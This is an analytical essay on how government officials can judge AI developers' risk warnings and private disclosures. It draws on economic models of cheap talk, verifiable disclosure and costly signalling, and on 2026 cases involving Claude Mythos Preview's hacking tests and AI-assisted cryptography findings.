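The low initial agreement suggests that the mechanisms are hard to recognise consistently, so another pair of researchers might have reached a different total. The choice of articles also mattered a lot, since lobbying appeared in 40% of those from the experts' collection but only 3% of those from Reuters. Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. They also urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which the counts alone cannot support.

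An official cannot use either study to judge whether a particular briefing was accurate. The experts in the interviews described how companies generally behave, and the newspaper articles could cover a private briefing only if somebody told a reporter about it. Checking a briefing would require comparing what the company said with its internal test results, which neither team had. Capture is also a separate question from accuracy, because it concerns whether policy serves the public. A company could tell officials the truth and still obtain a captured policy, or exaggerate and prompt a good one.

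### Whether the warnings are self-serving

People argue most fiercely about developers' forecasts that advanced AI could threaten humanity. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* observes that some people take the developers' alarm as proof that the danger is serious, while others see it as a plan to slow the huge capital spending that the AI race demands. On the cynical view, companies can't risk dropping out of the race alone, but they would save money if they all agreed to slow down.

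The people who spoke to the Associated Press made different accusations. Rolfes's was about investors and moats, and Shoker's was about distraction. Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI, pointed out that the companies planned to choose their own evaluators and were not asking for more oversight by CAISI. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson noted that OpenAI had recently paused the training of its most advanced models. The pause is the better answer, because a company gives up more by stopping work than by making a statement.

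Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that all the stories about corporate motives are "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

As evidence from outside experts, he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. He also lists people who left AI companies and then warned about them. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic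 in September 2026 and probably gave up millions.

This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the worry, but weaker evidence that the worry is justified. Researchers who are good at building AI systems may not be good at predicting their effects on the world, and worried people may be more willing to answer such a survey. Academics are not entirely independent of industry either, as ten of the interviews by Wei and colleagues suggested. Even if the researchers are right about the long run, an official cannot learn from their answers whether one company's new model is far ahead of the others.

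It is very hard to believe that Amodei adopted his views on AI risk to sell shares. Alexander's evidence on the companies' leaders includes a 62-page debate from October 2013, when Amodei did not work in the technology industry, in which he discussed the risk that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. In a 2017 podcast, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he talked about a race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped that they could be made to cooperate. His call in September 2026 to "pace the frontier" was similar.

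Alexander has a good answer to people who say the warnings are lies, but a much weaker one to Shoker, whose complaint doesn't depend on executives being insincere. An executive who has sincerely believed a warning for 13 years can still choose to repeat it when that is most profitable. He can also tell officials little about surveillance because he thinks extinction matters more. His early views aren't evidence about today's models, since he formed them before those models existed, and they might make him too quick to treat an ambiguous test result as confirmation.

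Kokotajlo doubts the companies' motives without doubting the danger. Alexander cites him as someone with no corporate motive who thinks AI will probably kill everyone. Yet he told the Associated Press that the companies' recent talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to act. He believes they are using their warnings to avoid stronger measures, and Anthropic's draft bill gives him some support because it is weaker than the one already on offer. The bill also counts against the view that the warnings are meant to bring in strict rules that crush smaller rivals, because a company with that aim would be unlikely to want a weaker bill.

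People who call the warnings about AI a trick also have interests. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups who want AI left unregulated have done much to spread this claim. He also concedes that well-funded groups are promoting the warnings, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. An official who rejected every claim from somebody with a stake would have to reject both sides of this dispute.

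### The price of alarming officials

Recent events give some support to Alexander's claim that the plots would be dumb. If the companies hoped to make Washington more helpful by frightening officials, the tactic has worked badly so far. According to Business Standard's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing to act* (2026), Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy" and called talk of risks to humanity a "hoax" designed to help China.

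By late October, people close to the White House and Congress were telling Curi that AI executives had become a political liability. Members of both parties wished the executives would stop talking and build safe products. Two Republican senators were among the critics. Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary", and John Curtis said it was hard to imagine a group more out of touch with ordinary Americans than AI executives. Lawmakers objected in particular that executives promise prosperity while also predicting disaster, sometimes in the same appearance.

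These drawbacks make it less likely that the warnings are a simple sales tactic, but they don't rule it out. A company can misjudge how officials will react, or may accept some irritation in Washington to impress investors, employees and voters. Silence also annoyed at least one official, who told Curi that Anthropic had been "hiding the ball" because Amodei had met Trump in late September without mentioning the incidents involving government websites. Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete.

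Officials were therefore asking executives for fewer frightening predictions and quicker reports of things that had gone wrong. Both requests are reasonable, but a company could easily take them as a reason to share fewer concerns in private too. Governments would lose little if Amodei gave fewer speeches about extinction, but much more if the reaction to those speeches made his staff reluctant to tell an agency privately that a new model worried them.

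## What an official can infer from an interested source

An official can learn something from a company's warning even when the company is an interested source, meaning one that gains or loses depending on what its listener believes. How much the official learns depends on how likely the company would have been to give the same warning about a harmless model.

An official can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, to calculate how much a developer's warning should change their estimate of the danger. Suppose the official thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model crosses some danger line, such as being able to complete a serious cyberattack without human help. The official also believes that this developer warns about roughly 90% of the models that cross the line and 50% of those that don't. Out of 100 such models, 20 cross the line,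 and the developer warns about roughly 18 of them. It also warns about roughly 40 of the other 80. Only 18 of its 58 warnings are correct, so a warning should raise the official's estimate from 20% to about 31%.

The developer calls the other 42 models "not dangerous", and two of them are dangerous, so an official who hears that answer should lower their estimate that a model is dangerous to about 5%. An official who dismisses this company as alarmist is right that its warnings are weak evidence, but misses that its reassurances are strong evidence.

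If the developer raised false alarms about only 10% of harmless models, it would give 18 correct warnings and 8 wrong ones, and a warning would raise the estimated chance that a model is dangerous to about 69%. It would still catch as many dangerous models as before. A developer that warned about every model would never miss a dangerous one, but officials would learn nothing from its warnings.

Officials rarely know a company's false-alarm rate. Suppose an official thinks the 50% and 10% rates are equally likely. A warning should then raise the official's estimate of the danger to about 43%. It should also raise the estimated chance that the company has the 50% rate from 50% to about 69%, because a company with that rate gives warnings more often.

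### Claims that nobody can check

The Bayesian example treats the developer's habits as fixed, but a company chooses its words partly by guessing how officials will react. This matters most for cheap talk, which means claims that a speaker can make freely and that nobody can check. A risk forecast in a private briefing comes close. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) works out how much a listener can learn from such claims when the speaker wants something different.

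In a simple version of their model, the true risk is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The developer knows the number and the official doesn't. The official wants a response that matches the risk, while the developer wants the official to act as if the risk were higher by some amount, b. Each is worse off the further the response is from the one they want, and both know b.

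Suppose a developer wants an official to think its model's risk is 0.1 higher than it is, and the official at first believes any number the developer gives. If the risk is 0.4, the developer would say 0.5. The official would learn to subtract 0.1, so the developer would start saying 0.6, and before long the official could learn nothing from the numbers. Rough statements like "low" and "high" are more reliable because the developer cannot exaggerate them slightly. It would have to say "high" instead of "low", which may raise the official's estimate more than the developer wants.

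At b = 0.1, the official can believe two messages, with the split at 0.3. "Low" means a risk between 0 and 0.3, and "high" means a risk between 0.3 and 1. The official responds at the average of the range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A developer whose risk is exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4. Both responses miss that by 0.25, so it has no reason to prefer either message. No developer gains by lying. One with a risk of 0.25 wants 0.35 and does better by saying "low", while one with a risk of 0.35 wants 0.45 and does better by saying "high".

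The split at 0.3 works because it already counts as "high" the developers who would exaggerate if the split were at 0.5. A split at 0.5 would fail because the official would respond at 0.25 to "low" and 0.75 to "high". A developer with a risk of 0.45 who wanted a response of 0.55 would then say "high", since 0.75 is closer.

For the same reason, a report of low risk from an alarmist source is more precise than a report of high risk. "Low" narrows the risk to a range 0.3 wide, but "high" leaves a range 0.7 wide, so an official who hears "high" learns only that the risk isn't low.

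By the same reasoning, the split for any b is at 0.5 minus twice b. At b = 0.25 the split reaches zero, so the "low" range disappears and the official cannot believe anything the developer says about the risk. A smaller b allows more messages. At 0.05 there can be three, covering 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47 and 0.47 to 1. Each range is wider than the one below it by four times b. The online tutorial *Cheap talk and strategic communication* calculates this pattern for different levels of bias. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found mistakes in the original proof that messages take the form of ranges, but confirmed the theorem with a correct proof.

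At b = 0.1, even a choice of two messages cuts the official's average squared error by about 63% compared with hearing nothing. The developer benefits as well. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both sides prefer the arrangement with the most messages when the speaker has not yet learned the truth. A company with a known slant would therefore be better off, on average, if officials could believe more of what it told them.

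But the model also allows an outcome that economists call babbling, in which words carry no information. If an agency ignores everything a company says about risk, the company has no reason to choose its words carefully, and the agency is then right to ignore them. An official who treats every warning as marketing may help cause this outcome.

People seem to be somewhat more honest than Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts. The laboratory study *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* found that speakers revealed less as their interests moved away from the listeners', as the theory predicts, but consistently revealed more than they would have if they cared only about their own payoffs. This is weak evidence about developers, because the participants were not companies with lawyers and a share price.

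Repeated dealings can also make a developer's claims more credible. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier research in which speakers came to be believed through reputation and a record of reliable behaviour. Developers brief many of the same officials about each new model, so a false alarm this year could make those officials less attentive next year. This works only if officials eventually learn whether a claim was true. They often can when the claim is about what a model does today. But they may never learn whether a forecast of large attacks was right, so a company can be wrong for years without damaging its record.

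### Evidence that a company can withhold but not fake

Officials are in a much stronger position if a company can hide a test result but cannot forge one. This is called verifiable disclosure. Milgrom (1981) studied it in *Good News and Bad News* using the example of a salesman and a buyer, though he also had regulated firms and regulators in mind. The salesman may report or conceal any data about the product but cannot misreport it. Sanford Grossman made essentially the same argument at about the same time.

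Suppose every developer has a safety score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely, and wants officials to think its model is safe. If officials assume that silent developers average 0.5, every developer above 0.5 will disclose its score. Those still silent then average 0.25, so officials lower their assumption, and every developer above 0.25 discloses too. This continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has no reason to disclose. Officials then assume that any silent developer has a score of 0, so they learn every developer's score.

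Milgrom's shorter proof starts from the fact that a company can always show its score, so none will accept a worse reputation than it deserves. Officials who understand the companies' incentives rate them correctly on average. Since no company is underrated and the average is right, none can be overrated either.

Vague statements don't help a company for long. Milgrom points out that when a salesman says a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer may infer that the product doesn't exceed it by much. An official who hears that a model scored "below the danger threshold" should likewise assume that it came close, because a company with a much lower score would have given the number.

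Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only some of the data. The salesman shows the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst piece shown. For example, a developer might run ten unrelated tests and show an official only the three best scores, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. If every score from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, the other seven could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.8 and would be expected to average 0.4. The official should therefore estimate the average of all ten at about 0.54, even though the three scores shown average 0.85. The official can make this estimate only if they know that the developer ran ten tests.

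Milgrom acknowledges that his main result depends on the strong assumption that the buyer can check both the data and the statement "I have reported everything I know".

### When officials cannot tell whether a test took place

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why managers often withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, even when publishing it would not help competitors. In the standard version of his answer, some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

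Suppose that only half the companies in the safety-score example have run the test, and that officials cannot tell which. Out of 1,000 companies, 500 have no result, and their models would average 0.5 if tested. Of the 500 with results, about 207 score below 0.41 and stay silent, and their models average about 0.21. The 707 silent companies therefore average about 0.41. Officials would assume that score for any silent company, so a company that scored exactly 0.41 gains nothing by publishing, and one that scored 0.1 gains a lot by staying silent.

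When every score is equally likely, the figure is the square root of the share of companies that have no evidence, divided by one plus that square root. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) gives the general formula, which also works for other distributions of scores.

| Chance that a company has evidence | How officials read silence | Silent companies that are hiding a result |
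|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

If companies had to run and log certain tests, they would move towards the bottom of this table, even without having to publish the results. Officials who know that a result exists can treat a refusal to show it as bad news, but if they don't know, they have to give a silent company some benefit of the doubt.

Officials need both the duty to test and the log. Without the log, they could not tell which companies had complied. A log without a duty might lead to less testing. If officials can see that a company ran no test, they have no particular reason to think badly of it, so they would assume a score of 0.5. Companies that did test would have to reveal their scores, which also average 0.5. A company with no idea how its test would go would therefore gain nothing on average by running it, and even a small cost could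 deter it. Testing is more attractive when it can be done in secret. If officials think half of companies have evidence, a company that tests in secret can publish a good score and withhold a bad one. Officials will then rate it at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.41 for a company with no result to show.

Penalties for hiding evidence also encourage disclosure. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which US regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. In the example where half the companies have evidence, suppose that hiding a result hurts a company as much as a 0.1 drop in its score. Companies would then hide only results below about 0.32. If disclosing a result did the same harm instead, they would hide everything below about 0.52. A developer that expects disclosure to bring a delay like the one that followed OpenAI's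 previews of GPT-5.6 may therefore hide even an average result.

### Signals that cost something

A company with no evidence to show can still make a claim more credible by taking on a burden to back it up. Michael Spence's 1973 paper on the job market is the classic account. As Milgrom summarises it, talented workers acquire education to show employers that they are talented. This works only if education is harder for less talented workers, since otherwise everyone would acquire it and employers would learn nothing from it.

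Suppose a reputation for care is worth $100 million to a developer, and it can earn one by opening its records to inspectors. A careful company would spend $20 million on staff time and minor repairs. A careless one would spend $150 million because the inspectors would find much more to fix. Only the careful company would accept inspection, so officials could tell the two apart. They couldn't if inspection cost both companies the same, because both would accept at $20 million and both would refuse at $150 million. A high cost alone is therefore weak evidence, and officials should ask how much more the signal would cost a company whose claim was false.

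A pause in training passes this test fairly well. Two companies that stop work for a month may lose similar amounts of time and revenue, but the one that fears its model also avoids the harm it expects, so the pause is less of a sacrifice for it. OpenAI's pause is therefore decent evidence that the company was worried, and weaker evidence that the worry was correct. Officials could infer little from it if the company had wanted to use the computers for something else that month.

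The timing of a signal's cost also matters. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) analyses how a state about to develop very powerful AI could convince a rival that it would not abuse its advantage. It models four kinds of signal. A state can tie its hands, so that it incurs a cost only if it later breaks its word. It can accept a sunk cost, which it incurs up front whatever happens next. It can also take on costs that arrive in instalments, or costs that it may be able to reduce later. Developers have similar choices. A public promise to stop at some danger threshold ties a company's hands only if breaking it would harm the company, for example because a customer could cancel a contract. Past spending on safety shows that a company cared about safety at the time, but it may not reveal much about what the company will do under pressure next year.

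### Rivals and second opinions

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines whether competing parties, such as rival companies, will expose one another's exaggerations when they can withhold evidence but not fake it. An official who is well informed about the issue and each party's motives, and who reads silence sceptically, may not need competition, because a single party will already reveal everything. An official who lacks that knowledge or sophistication cannot generally count on competition to bring out the truth, though it is more useful when the parties want sufficiently opposed things.

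Developers that compete in the market may still share interests before a regulator. Two companies that both want to avoid a licensing law have no reason to correct each other when they tell a committee that current safeguards are adequate. A company has much more reason to correct a rival that claims its model is uniquely capable. Even then, the company can usually offer results only for its own models, because it has no access to the rival's unreleased ones.

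Kartik and colleagues show that a second source can make the first less forthcoming. Suppose a company's score is just bad enough that the company considers hiding it. If hiding carries a penalty, the company will stay silent only if officials then think better of it than it deserves. It expects a rival's evidence to move officials towards the truth, which makes silence less useful, so it discloses more. If disclosing costs money instead, officials think worse of the silent company than it deserves. The company can then hope the rival's evidence will correct them for free, so it discloses less. In some of the paper's examples, the official ends up worse off with two sources than with one, even though the two want opposite things.

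An official may also have to choose between a developer, which knows more, and a government expert, whose aims are closer to the official's own. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, found that a leader who consults both kinds of adviser may do better to drop the like-minded one as the better-informed one becomes more biased, because this keeps the better-informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader should replace the better-informed adviser instead. A plausible reason for the first result is that an official with other advice reacts less to any one message, so a developer that exaggerates runs less risk of pushing the official too far. These findings are little reason to abandon government testing, because testers examine the model themselves and can supply evidence that does not depend on the developer's honesty.

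### Statements against interest

Biased advisers are sometimes more useful than neutral ones. Calvert (1985) showed in *The Value of Biased Information* that a rational decision maker can have good reason to consult sources that share his leaning, even if their advice is no easier to get and he does not enjoy hearing it. Myers (1998) applied the idea to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*. She argues that when an adviser who usually supports a course of action speaks against it, leaders learn something about the danger that a neutral adviser could not have told them.

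Suppose an official will restrict a model only if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 60%, and that the starting estimate is again 20%. A warning from a neutral expert who is right 80% of the time, whether the model is dangerous or harmless, raises the estimate to only 50%, so the official won't restrict the model whatever the expert says. A developer that is reluctant to give warnings might give them for 30% of dangerous models and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would warn about 60 of the 200 dangerous ones and 16 of the 800 harmless ones. Its warning therefore raises the estimate to about 79%, and the official restricts the model.

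However, this developer says nothing about 140 of the 200 dangerous models. Its reassurance lowers the estimated chance that a model is dangerous only from 20% to about 15%, so it would be a serious mistake for an official to take comfort from it.

To use this reasoning, an official has to know what the company would prefer them to believe on the particular point. When a company that is about to sell shares reports that its own AI agents broke into somebody else's servers, it is probably speaking against its interest. A warning that its new model is extremely powerful, however, may also be an advertisement. An admission counts for less if the victims were about to disclose the break-in anyway. A company that understands that officials reason this way could also admit to small failures to earn trust for a larger claim.

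### Where the models fit badly

All these models simplify the company, usually by giving it one motive that everyone knows. Kartik and colleagues, for instance, assume that each source's bias is common knowledge. But developers have reasons both to overstate and to understate risk, and the balance can differ between a hacking test and an incident. In the cheap-talk example, "high" means a risk of about 0.65 if the company wants to raise the official's response by 0.1, and about 0.85 if it wants to lower the response by 0.1. An official who isn't sure which the company wants cannot settle on either figure.

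The models also tend to assume that the company knows the truth. According to *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), researchers still have no settled way to turn results on standard tests into a measure of risk. A developer may know exactly how many software flaws its model found but have little idea how many attacks will follow. In the Bayesian calculation, a 50% false alarm rate weakens a warning equally whether the false alarms come from dishonesty or honest error. The cause matters a great deal when choosing a remedy, however, because penalties for hiding evidence cannot make a company reveal what it does not know.

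Several companies can also make the same honest mistake. Suppose two developers each have the alarmist record from the first example. If they reach their conclusions independently, their two warnings raise an estimate of 20% to about 45%. If both relied on the same flawed test, the second warning adds nothing, and the estimate should stay at the 31% reached after the first. Officials who count warnings without checking whether they share a source will become too confident.

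Sometimes a company decides how much to find out. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei 2015) extends Crawford and Sobel's model to an adviser who must pay to gather information before speaking, as lobbyists do when they study a regulation. A developer may not run a test because it fears that a bad result could appear in court. It can then tell officials truthfully that it has no evidence of danger.

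Real briefings also mix kinds of communication that economists usually study separately. An executive may give a forecast that nobody can check, show a test log that would be hard to forge, and add a written estimate that could embarrass the company later if it proved false. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2004) models a speaker who can make both claims that are easy to falsify without penalty and claims that are difficult or risky to falsify. As that difficulty or risk becomes small, the results approach those for pure cheap talk. An official can therefore expect to gain little by asking for a claim in writing if companies face no consequences for writing down false ones.

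Finally, officials have interests of their own. One agency may want to use a model for spying, another may need a threat to justify its budget, and an administration that has promised not to regulate may prefer good news. In the cheap-talk model, how much an official can learn depends on the gap between the responses the two sides want. If a developer wants the response to be 0.1 above the true risk and an official wants it to be 0.15 below, the gap is 0.25, and nothing the developer says can be informative. A colleague in another agency who only wanted the response to match the risk could still learn something from the same company.

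## How two private disclosures became government positions

Enough is public about two private disclosures in 2026 to trace how each went from the developer to an official position. The first was Anthropic's warning in the spring about Claude Mythos Preview. The second became public in December, when US agencies announced that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting some of the encryption in use today. Officials had to run the model to check the first claim, while checking the second required a copy of the finding and people who could follow the mathematics.

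### Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026

At first, officials relied on Anthropic's private warnings and briefings for what they knew about the model. Anthropic briefed agencies including CAISI and CISA before any outside release. Outsiders don't know whether the agencies saw test records or only heard a description. CISA still had no access to the model on 21 April, so it couldn't have checked the claims by running the model by then.

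A week later, California's Cybersecurity Integration Center published its bulletin, most of which passed on what "Anthropic reports". The bulletin lists four sources: Anthropic's own overview of the model, the security firms Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks, and Reuters. Nearly all of its evidence about what the model can do leads back to Anthropic. It cites Palo Alto Networks for how Anthropic describes the model, and Reuters for a breach of access. It cites Mandiant as saying that a model with "this level of capability" endangers every system it can reach, which assumes the model has that capability. An official who treated these as four independent sources would be making the same mistake as one who counted two warnings based on a single flawed test as separate evidence.

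The breach is a second example of this reliance. Journalists reported that three people had gained unauthorised access to Mythos through an outside vendor's systems, but the center relied on Anthropic's assurance that the company had cut off the access and knew of no similar problem. The center then wrote that the breach did not change the "core assessment" of the model's abilities, although it cites no government test to support that assessment.

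Even so, California probably risked little by trusting Anthropic. The center told public bodies to use multi-factor authentication, change default passwords, patch critical flaws faster and keep better lists of the software they run, all of which they should do even if Mythos is only half as capable as Anthropic said. The center would have needed much better evidence to tell hospitals to disconnect equipment or to spend most of their security budget on this one threat.

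### How much UK AISI's test confirmed

UK AISI did get to run the model. In its test, Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts. This is good evidence for one of Anthropic's claims, that the model could complete long, multi-step attacks under controlled conditions. AISI had no financial stake in the result, and a model is very unlikely to get through 32 steps by luck.

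With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even at 7%, an attacker who can try ten times without the defenders noticing has about an even chance of getting through at least once. A modest improvement in a later model could also matter a lot. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, finishing 30% of the time would imply a success rate of about 96% on each step. At 98% a step, the model would finish more than half of its attempts.

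Officials could learn much less from this test about Anthropic's claim that the model had found thousands of serious flaws. The people who build a simulated network choose its weaknesses, and exploiting those is different from finding an unknown flaw in software that experts have examined for decades. The test also does not show how the model would do against a company whose staff notice the attack and respond.

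Fixes by software maintainers, such as OpenBSD's, confirm individual flaws but not the total, because Anthropic chose the examples. Officials could check the total without access to the model if Anthropic gave them its full list and experts examined 50 flaws drawn at random. If all 50 were real and serious, officials could be 95% confident that at least 94% of the flaws on the list were too. However, they would need to hold a long list of unfixed flaws, and its theft would be a disaster.

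The government's exercise on classified systems may be better evidence than anything Anthropic published, since it involved real systems that the company hadn't picked as examples. Even the more cautious of the two public accounts supports the claim that Mythos can find flaws in real systems quickly, but outsiders can't tell how many of those flaws it could exploit.

### From the warning to policy

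By June, Anthropic's prediction that hacking abilities like those of Mythos would soon spread had become an official view. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said they expected such abilities to become broadly available within the year, whatever AI companies did to restrict them. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the agencies wrote. The head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate and the acting director of CISA both signed the statement.

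CyberScoop notes that the agencies did not specifically cite secret or classified sources for this conclusion. They may have had some, reasoned from public facts such as how quickly rivals had caught up with earlier models, or taken the view from the developers. Agreement between Anthropic and five governments would be impressive if the governments had reached their view independently, but outsiders can't tell whether they did.

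Mythos probably also influenced Trump's June order on early access to frontier models, though the evidence is circumstantial. Trump signed the order eight weeks after the Mythos announcement. Its "trusted partners" resemble the companies to which Anthropic had already given early access to Mythos. The order also covers hacking but not biological weapons, which is hard to explain unless officials had Mythos, or something like it, in mind.

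But there were other influences on the order. CAISI was already testing models under voluntary agreements, and OpenAI had briefed congressional staff in April about the cyber threats from its own models. The Mythos warnings may have affected the order's scope more than the decision to issue it. A draft from before March would help to settle this.

### The encryption papers that Anthropic published

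Most encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, one of the oldest methods still in wide use, relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem, the discrete logarithm. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems quickly.

Nobody has built such a machine yet, but governments are already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which aims to resist quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. Two of the main new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly speaking, an attacker has to find the grid point closest to a given position.

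On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four theoretical papers on lattices. The company said an unreleased version of Claude had found a new approach to some of the mathematics behind the two standards. The main result is an attack for quantum computers that beats the known ones, but only on keys far larger than anyone uses. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems, but they did lower its long-term confidence in "structured" lattices, whose repeating pattern keeps keys short.

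Outsiders were able to check this. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic showed the work to the US government and to outside cryptographers before publishing it. The cryptographers belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of well-known specialists that formed as rumours of a breakthrough spread. *Adversaries Are Already Collecting* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes the group's finding that "the scale of the new attack is galactic".

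Computer scientists call a method "galactic" if it is faster than the alternatives only on problems too large to arise in practice. As an invented example, suppose the old attack on a key of size n takes 2ⁿ steps and the new one takes 2ⁿᐟ² × 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. The new attack is faster once n passes 2,000. At n = 400, however, the new attack takes 2¹²⁰⁰ steps and the old one takes 2⁴⁰⁰, so nobody would use the new one.

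The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that five members of the group explained the limits of the work to Fortune. Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said Anthropic had found no better attack on the standards themselves, and that lattices without the repeating pattern now looked more secure. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM thought researchers might improve the attack, but that it would still be very far from practical. Daniele Micciancio of UC San Diego warned companies not to abandon the move to lattices, because that would leave them with older methods such as RSA, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources.

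The reviewers therefore agreed with Anthropic that the result was no danger today. They could judge the mathematics from the papers, but they couldn't tell from the papers alone how much of it Claude had done and how much Anthropic's staff had done. Investors would care who had done the work, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* mentions that Anthropic had recently gone public.

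### The findings that nobody has published

Two days after the papers came out, the NSA announced that "Frontier SI companies" had disclosed recent discoveries that affect the security of some cryptographic systems in use. SI, short for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for advanced AI. Some people assumed that the NSA meant Anthropic's papers, and the betting site Polymarket told its followers that it did.

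They were probably wrong. A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery but would not name the companies, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a report by Wall Street Journal journalists in the Hindustan Times. Faisal's (2026) *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* cites a Financial Times report that unpublished breakthroughs by the two companies had prompted the warning. The outside cryptographers' reassuring review of the lattice papers therefore doesn't apply to these other findings. The agencies haven't disclosed which encryption methods are affected, how badly, or whether anyone outside the government and the companies has seen the findings.

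The NSA issued two public statements that day, one alone and one with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD). In its own release, the NSA (2026) wrote of a "significant threat". In the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, the three agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts had seen no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption.

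| | NSA's own release | Joint statement |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Owners, operators and vendors of national security systems | Industry, critical infrastructure and the public |
| What it assesses | The AI discoveries together with quantum computing | Recent AI advances |
| Assessment | A "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information | No "immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography |
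| Companies' part | They disclosed the discoveries | They disclosed the discoveries and advised on the assessment |
| Advice | Speed up the move to post-quantum methods immediately | Upgrade faster, with no specific timetable |

### Whether the two statements agree

The two statements are consistent if read closely. The NSA attributed the "significant threat" to the new discoveries "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", not to the discoveries alone.

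In their joint statement, the agencies denied only that the threat was both immediate and widespread. They did not rule out a weakness that attackers could use now against a few systems, or one that will affect many systems in several years. A bank manager who reads the sentence quickly may conclude that there is no threat.

A threat can also be serious without being immediate. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Suppose a foreign agency today records a diplomatic cable that must stay secret for 25 years. If someone finds a practical way to break the encryption in 15 years, the agency can read the cable ten years too soon, and the sender can do nothing in the meantime to prevent it. If replacing the embassy's equipment takes five years, everything it sends during that time is also exposed. The same attack poses little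 risk to a shopper whose card expires in three years.

Hardware raises a similar problem. The NSA noted that the cryptography in firmware, the basic software built into a device, may be difficult to update for as long as the device is in use. A radio the army buys this year with old protections might still be in service when those protections fail. Military network operators therefore have reason to act now on a danger that most businesses can deal with over the next few years.

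The companies' part in the joint assessment deserves some suspicion. Freedom Bunker quotes the agencies as having reached it "in consultation with" the companies, and The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) also reports that they assessed the situation together. The agencies had to talk to the people who made the discoveries, but a developer that has just found a weakness in the world's encryption would like the government to urge calm, since panic could bring lawsuits or new restrictions. Still, the NSA also approved the milder wording, and it may simply be accurate, so it would be wrong to blame the companies for it without more evidence.

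Much of the advice also predated the disclosures. In June Trump had signed Executive Order 14412, a different order from the one on frontier models. According to Matishak and Martin, it gave agencies until 2035 to finish the move to post-quantum methods, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. On 1 October the NSA (2026) announced further measures to protect national security systems from quantum computers. Its rules require new purchases for those systems to use quantum-resistant methods from January 2027. The disclosures seem to have added urgency to an existing policy, so the government risked less by believing them than it would have without that policy. The move is still expensive. CBS News reports that the NSA wants operators to isolate and monitor systems they can't fix straight away.

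### What the secret findings might be

Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor, suggested two explanations for the NSA's warning, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). A developer might have found a faster way for ordinary computers to attack the problems behind RSA and elliptic curves, or the NSA might have been broadly worried about the claimed breakthrough on lattices. The first would be much more urgent than the lattice papers, because attackers wouldn't have to wait for a quantum computer.

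The second explanation fits the evidence poorly. The NSA is still telling people to adopt lattice-based standards, which would be odd advice if it had just lost confidence in them. The explanation also contradicts what the unnamed official told the Journal.

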